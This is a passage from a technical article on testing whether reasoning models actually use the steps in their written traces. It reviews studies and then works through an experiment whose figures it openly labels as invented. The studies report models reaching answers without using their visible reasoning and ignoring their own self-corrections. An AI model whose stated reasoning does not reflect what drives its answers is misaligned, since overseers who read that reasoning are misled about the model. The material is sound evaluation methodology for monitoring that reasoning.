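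On a set of difficult competition problems, the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the steps may be decorative.

The 0.7 threshold is much too strict for that purpose, because neither of the two kinds of influence that the score was designed to detect can score above 0.5. In the first, the answer needs both this step and the earlier ones. Altering the step can then have an effect of up to 1 while the earlier steps are intact, but none once they are damaged, because the answer is already lost. In the second, the step is purely a backup, so altering it has no effect while the earlier steps are intact and an effect of up to 1 when they are damaged.

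A step scores above 0.5 only if it matters in both conditions. It can do that most simply by stating the answer, since a model that copies its last line will follow the step whatever comes before it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

Asking for an answer immediately after a step can also make early steps look decorative when they aren't. If a solution needs 20 more calculations, the model may give the right answer 1% of the time after a correct step and 0.5% after an altered one. The step's score would be near zero even if every later line used it, because the model hadn't yet had a chance to use it.

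The results for self-verification steps are harder to dismiss. About 12% of these steps scored below 0.005 in the DeepSeek model, and 21% did in Nemotron, a smaller model. In such cases, altering the steps before the check changed the answer from right to wrong, even though the check could contain enough information to get it right. A trace can therefore contain a sound correction that the model doesn't use when it answers.

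Zhao and colleagues tried to make the models use these checks. They took the average hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added the difference to the hidden states of the ignored checks. At best, this restored the right answer in about 51% of cases. In another test, they added the same difference to the hidden states of false steps that the DeepSeek model had ignored. On problems from one competition, this made its answer wrong 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect therefore wasn't just general disruption.

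### Testing the tests

All these methods give numbers, but none of the studies above used traces whose faithfulness was known in advance. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to create cases where it is known, using a framework they call Causal Diagnosticity.

One method uses two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and the other to treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version but not to the second. In the main experiments, the researchers make the edit by putting the new fact in the model's prompt, and they supply the explanations instead of having the model write them.

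They then give a faithfulness test the first version of the model and both explanations. The test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher:

> D = number of pairs with score(faithful) > score(unfaithful) / number of pairs

A test that scored at random, without ties, would get 0.5. An early draft of the paper gives these results for truncation and inserted mistakes, both scored by the change in the answer's probability:

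| Task | Truncation, Qwen2.5-7B | Truncation, Gemma 2 9B | Mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B | Mistakes, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Completing an analogy | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Counting objects | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Combining several facts | 0.490 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 0.550 |

Averaged over the eight results, truncation scores 0.46 and inserted mistakes 0.51, so neither does better than chance. Truncation did well on fact checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher more often than not. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a short explanation can leave a fragment that makes little sense, so the test may partly measure how a model reacts to broken text.

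The usual version of each test records only whether the answer changed. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, that version of the truncation test scored 0.030 instead of 0.752, and that version of the inserted-mistakes test scored 0.074 instead of 0.493. Much of this gap arises because the formula counts ties as failures. Scores tie when the answer changes for both explanations or for neither. A test that always tied would score 0, although it would be no worse than guessing. Counting each tie as half a success would give a fairer comparison.

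The known answers aren't always reliable either. If an edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the analogy scores are weak evidence about the tests. An edited model could also accept the new fact without using it to answer. For example, it might deny that Rihanna is a singer only because the prompt seems to call for a no, in which case neither explanation is faithful.

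The ranking of the tests changed between versions of the paper. In the draft, paraphrasing was the most reliable test, beating chance in five of eight results. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava report that replacing the trace with filler performed best overall, and that performance varied with the task and the model. They also found that scores based on probabilities were generally more diagnostic than yes-or-no scores, but could be sensitive to noise.

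The benchmark also covers self-repair poorly, because its explanations are mostly a sentence or two about a fact, which leaves little room for a model to make an error, notice it and recover. A test could do well on the benchmark and still give the wrong result on a long trace in which the model corrects itself. A closer match would use models trained to solve the same multi-step problems, some by using their written intermediate results and others by ignoring them. Both kinds would need to be able to correct a planted mistake.

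## A complete test worked through with numbers

The experiment and numbers in this section are invented. They show how the sham edit, the labels and the correction for dilution work together, and where the result can go wrong.

### The questions and the edits

An experimenter wants to know how much a reasoning model's answers depend on the intermediate results in its traces. The experimenter starts with 1,000 open-answer word problems, all longer than the pen problem, and keeps 300 that the model answers correctly with a trace and rarely without one.

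Testing only problems the model has solved can change the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this effect on arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate the right answer after any change. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. ZhipuAI's GLM-5.3 gave the matching answer on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had solved in their original form. The result of the invented test therefore describes these 300 questions rather than the model's reasoning in general.

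For each question, the experimenter picks a calculation that comes before the trace first states its answer and cuts the trace there. The model then continues once from each of three versions:

- a sham edit, which keeps the original step
- an off-policy wrong step, with an error that the model would almost never make
- an on-policy wrong step, which the experimenter gets by sampling that step from the model until it makes a mistake

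The on-policy version requires a calculation that the model sometimes gets wrong. The experimenter also works out beforehand which answer each wrong step implies, and replaces any step that implies the original answer.

### Results for the off-policy step

The answer changes on 12 questions after the sham edit (4%) and on 57 after the off-policy wrong step (19%). By the usual rule, the written step didn't matter in the other 81% of traces. The labels give a different picture:

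| Text label | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Bypass | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Uptake | 27 | 48 | 75 |
| Unresolved | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| All | 243 | 57 | 300 |

More than half of the 243 recoveries are explicit corrections, which the model could hardly have written without reading the false step. Another 97 are silent recoveries, made up of the 70 bypasses and the 27 traces that build on the false number but still end in the original answer. The remaining 6 are unresolved because their text is too unclear to classify as explicit or silent.

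The uptake share is 75/300, or 0.25, so the corrected ratio is

> (0.19 − 0.04) / 0.25 = 0.60

When the model built on the false step, doing so raised the chance of a new answer by an estimated 60 percentage points. This is a much stronger dependence than one would infer from the 19%.

Statisticians call an edit used in this way an instrumental variable, and *FACT-E* (2026) treats randomly injected errors in reasoning as one. *An instrumental variable method for point processes* (2023) lists three assumptions behind the ratio. Two of them are easy to meet here:

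- Randomisation requires that the choice of edit have nothing to do with the question. Every question gets every edit, so it doesn't.
- Monotonicity requires that the edit never make uptake less likely. After a sham edit there is no false step to build on, so it can't.

The third is the exclusion restriction, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls a strong assumption that researchers have to defend case by case.

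The experimenter can partly check whether the wrong step affects answers only through uptake by looking at the 225 questions without uptake. Suppose the answer changed on 8 of them after the sham edit and on 9 after the wrong step. The wrong step then seems to have had almost no other effect, although it could have changed some answers and prevented others from changing.

The choice of control matters too. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that an effect should exceed the variation caused by both harmless rewording and random sampling. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) study a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. They conclude that much of the raw change came from disrupting the format. In the invented test, suppose that inserting a correct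 step in the same style as the wrong one changes 6% of answers. With that control, the ratio is (0.19 − 0.06)/0.25, or 0.52.

### Results for the on-policy step

When the wrong step is one of the model's own mistakes, the model builds on it twice as often:

| | Off-policy step | On-policy step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-change rate | 57 of 300 (19%) | 102 of 300 (34%) |
| Uptake share | 75 of 300 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
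| Answers changed after uptake | 48 of 75 (64%) | 96 of 150 (64%) |
| Answers changed without uptake | 9 of 225 (4%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Corrected ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The on-policy ratio is (0.34 − 0.04)/0.50, which is again 0.60. When the model used the false step, its answer depended on that step to the same degree in both tests. The answer-change rate nearly doubled, from 19% to 34%, because the model repaired its own kind of error less often than the strange one. Comparing only those two rates could wrongly suggest that the tests had found different levels of dependence on the trace.

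Adjusting only for the background rate wouldn't reveal this. Silver and colleagues report recovery as a percentage of the success rate without an edit. With the sham edit as the baseline, recovery is 84% for the off-policy step (0.81/0.96) and 69% for the on-policy step (0.66/0.96), so the two still look very different.

Each ratio covers only the traces with uptake, so the two ratios are averages over different sets of questions (75 and 150).

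### Intervals from resampling questions

With only 300 questions, the ratio is uncertain. The experimenter can estimate how uncertain with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment with new questions:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from the original 300, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the results for each question together, including its sham edit and its labels.
3. Recalculate the two answer-change rates, the uptake share and the ratio.
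4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated estimates, such as this ratio. An alternative for large samples is the formula that *Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance* (2021) derives for ordinary trials. Adapted to this design, the formula uses the value Y − S − 0.60U for each question. Y is 1 if the answer changed after the wrong step, S is 1 if it changed after the sham edit, and U is 1 if the model showed uptake; each is 0 otherwise.

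The result depends slightly on how many questions changed after both edits. Suppose 6 did, 4 with uptake and 2 without. The standard deviation of the values is then about 0.32, and the standard error of the ratio is

> 0.32 / √300 / 0.25 = 0.074

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.75 for the off-policy ratio, and the bootstrap should give nearly the same interval. The on-policy interval is narrower, about 0.51 to 0.69, mainly because the uptake share is twice as large.

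The two ratios match exactly because the numbers were chosen that way. In a real test of this size, the interval for their difference would extend roughly 0.15 in either direction, so equal estimates wouldn't prove equal dependence. An experimenter who wants to claim that two ratios are the same should decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that sets such limits beforehand and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent here is to run the sham edit twice and check that the measured difference between the two runs is close to zero.

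Generating more continuations per question reduces the noise but doesn't add questions. With eight continuations each, the experimenter would have 2,400 results, and treating them as independent would give 19% plus or minus 1.6 points. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin is 3.3 points. Miller gives a real example from a reading test with several questions per passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Resampling whole questions avoids the mistake, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, has a function for it. Jia and Mu calculated the intervals around their main rates with a formula for independent observations, although up to 15 of their continuations came from the same question. They did repeat their analysis of difficulty with the results grouped by question, and the finding remained.

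### What a different judge would do to the ratio

The bootstrap takes the labels as given. Suppose a judge with different instructions relabels 30 of the 70 bypasses as uptake. No answer changes, so the top of the ratio stays at 0.15, but the uptake share rises to 105/300:

> 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43

This is below the interval of 0.45 to 0.75. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the choice of questions, and real judges disagree enough that a shift of 30 labels isn't extreme. If the experimenter used the new judge only for the off-policy traces, their ratio would differ from the on-policy ratio of 0.60 entirely because of the labels.

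The 15 unresolved cases add further doubt, because 9 of them ended in a new answer. If all 15 were uptake, the ratio would be 0.15/0.30, or 0.50.

Human labels can help correct the uptake share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample labelled by both people and the judge to estimate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rules out. The standard correction is

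> true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people label 100 of the off-policy continuations and find 25 cases of uptake. The judge found 20 of these, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It correctly ruled out 72 of the other 75, so its specificity is 0.96. The corrected uptake share is (0.25 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or 0.276, and the ratio falls to 0.54.

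But the sensitivity estimate of 20 out of 25 comes from a small sample, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.91. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio anywhere from 0.41 to 0.62. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections from small samples can become unstable. The experimenter should label more continuations by hand, and resample the hand-labelled set in each round of the bootstrap so that the interval includes this uncertainty.

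### When the edit uses up the token limit

The ratio fails if an edit changes the recorded answer without any uptake. This can happen, for example, when a model reaches the token limit, the maximum amount of text the software lets it write. Von Recum and colleagues found that recovery often lengthens the trace, so a model may reach that limit after an edit.

Suppose the experimenter had set a lower limit, and 24 of the 140 traces with corrections ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If the scoring software counts a missing answer as a changed one, the total rises from 57 to 81, or 27%:

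> (0.27 − 0.04) / 0.25 = 0.92

At 0.92, the model now seems to depend almost completely on the false step, because of 24 traces in which it rejected that step. The earlier check on the 225 questions without uptake reveals the problem, because 33 of their answers now count as changed after the wrong step, compared with 8 after the sham edit. The problem would be easy to miss without that check, since 0.92 is a plausible value and the sham edit hardly lengthens the trace.

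Leaving out the unfinished traces isn't a reliable solution. It would restore the ratio to 0.60 here, provided that none of those questions had changed after the sham edit. But if the limit had instead cut off 15 of the 27 uptake traces that were going to return to the original answer, leaving those out would give 45/60, or 0.75. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, point out that accuracy among finished responses describes a group that changes with the token limit. They treat an unfinished response as a separate outcome because nobody knows how it would have ended.

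The experimenter can at least calculate the range of possible results. The ratio is 0.60 if all 24 unfinished traces would have kept the original answer, and 0.92 if all would have changed it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for judges, which can also run out of tokens before giving a verdict. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports results for all questions, for finished responses only, and for questions that every model finished. An edit test could do the same, except that the last group would be questions where all three versions of the trace finished. The best solution is to continue the unfinished traces with a higher token limit.

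### What to report

| What the report should contain | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| How the experimenter chose the questions, and the question-only accuracy | Applying the result to questions unlike those in the test |
| The position and source of each edit, and the answer it implies | Comparing answer-change rates from different kinds of edit as if they measured the same thing |
| The answer-change rate after a sham edit of the same questions | Counting random variation as an effect of the edit |
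| A table of text labels against answers | Treating every unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored the text |
| Answers changed without uptake, compared with the sham edit | Trusting the ratio when the edit affects answers in some other way |
| The judge's instructions, its agreement with people, and the ratio under other plausible labels | Mistaking a labelling choice for a property of the model |
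| The number of questions and of continuations, with intervals from resampling questions | Treating repeated continuations as independent evidence |
| The number of unfinished traces for each edit, and the ratio with all of them counted each way | Counting a missing answer as a changed one |
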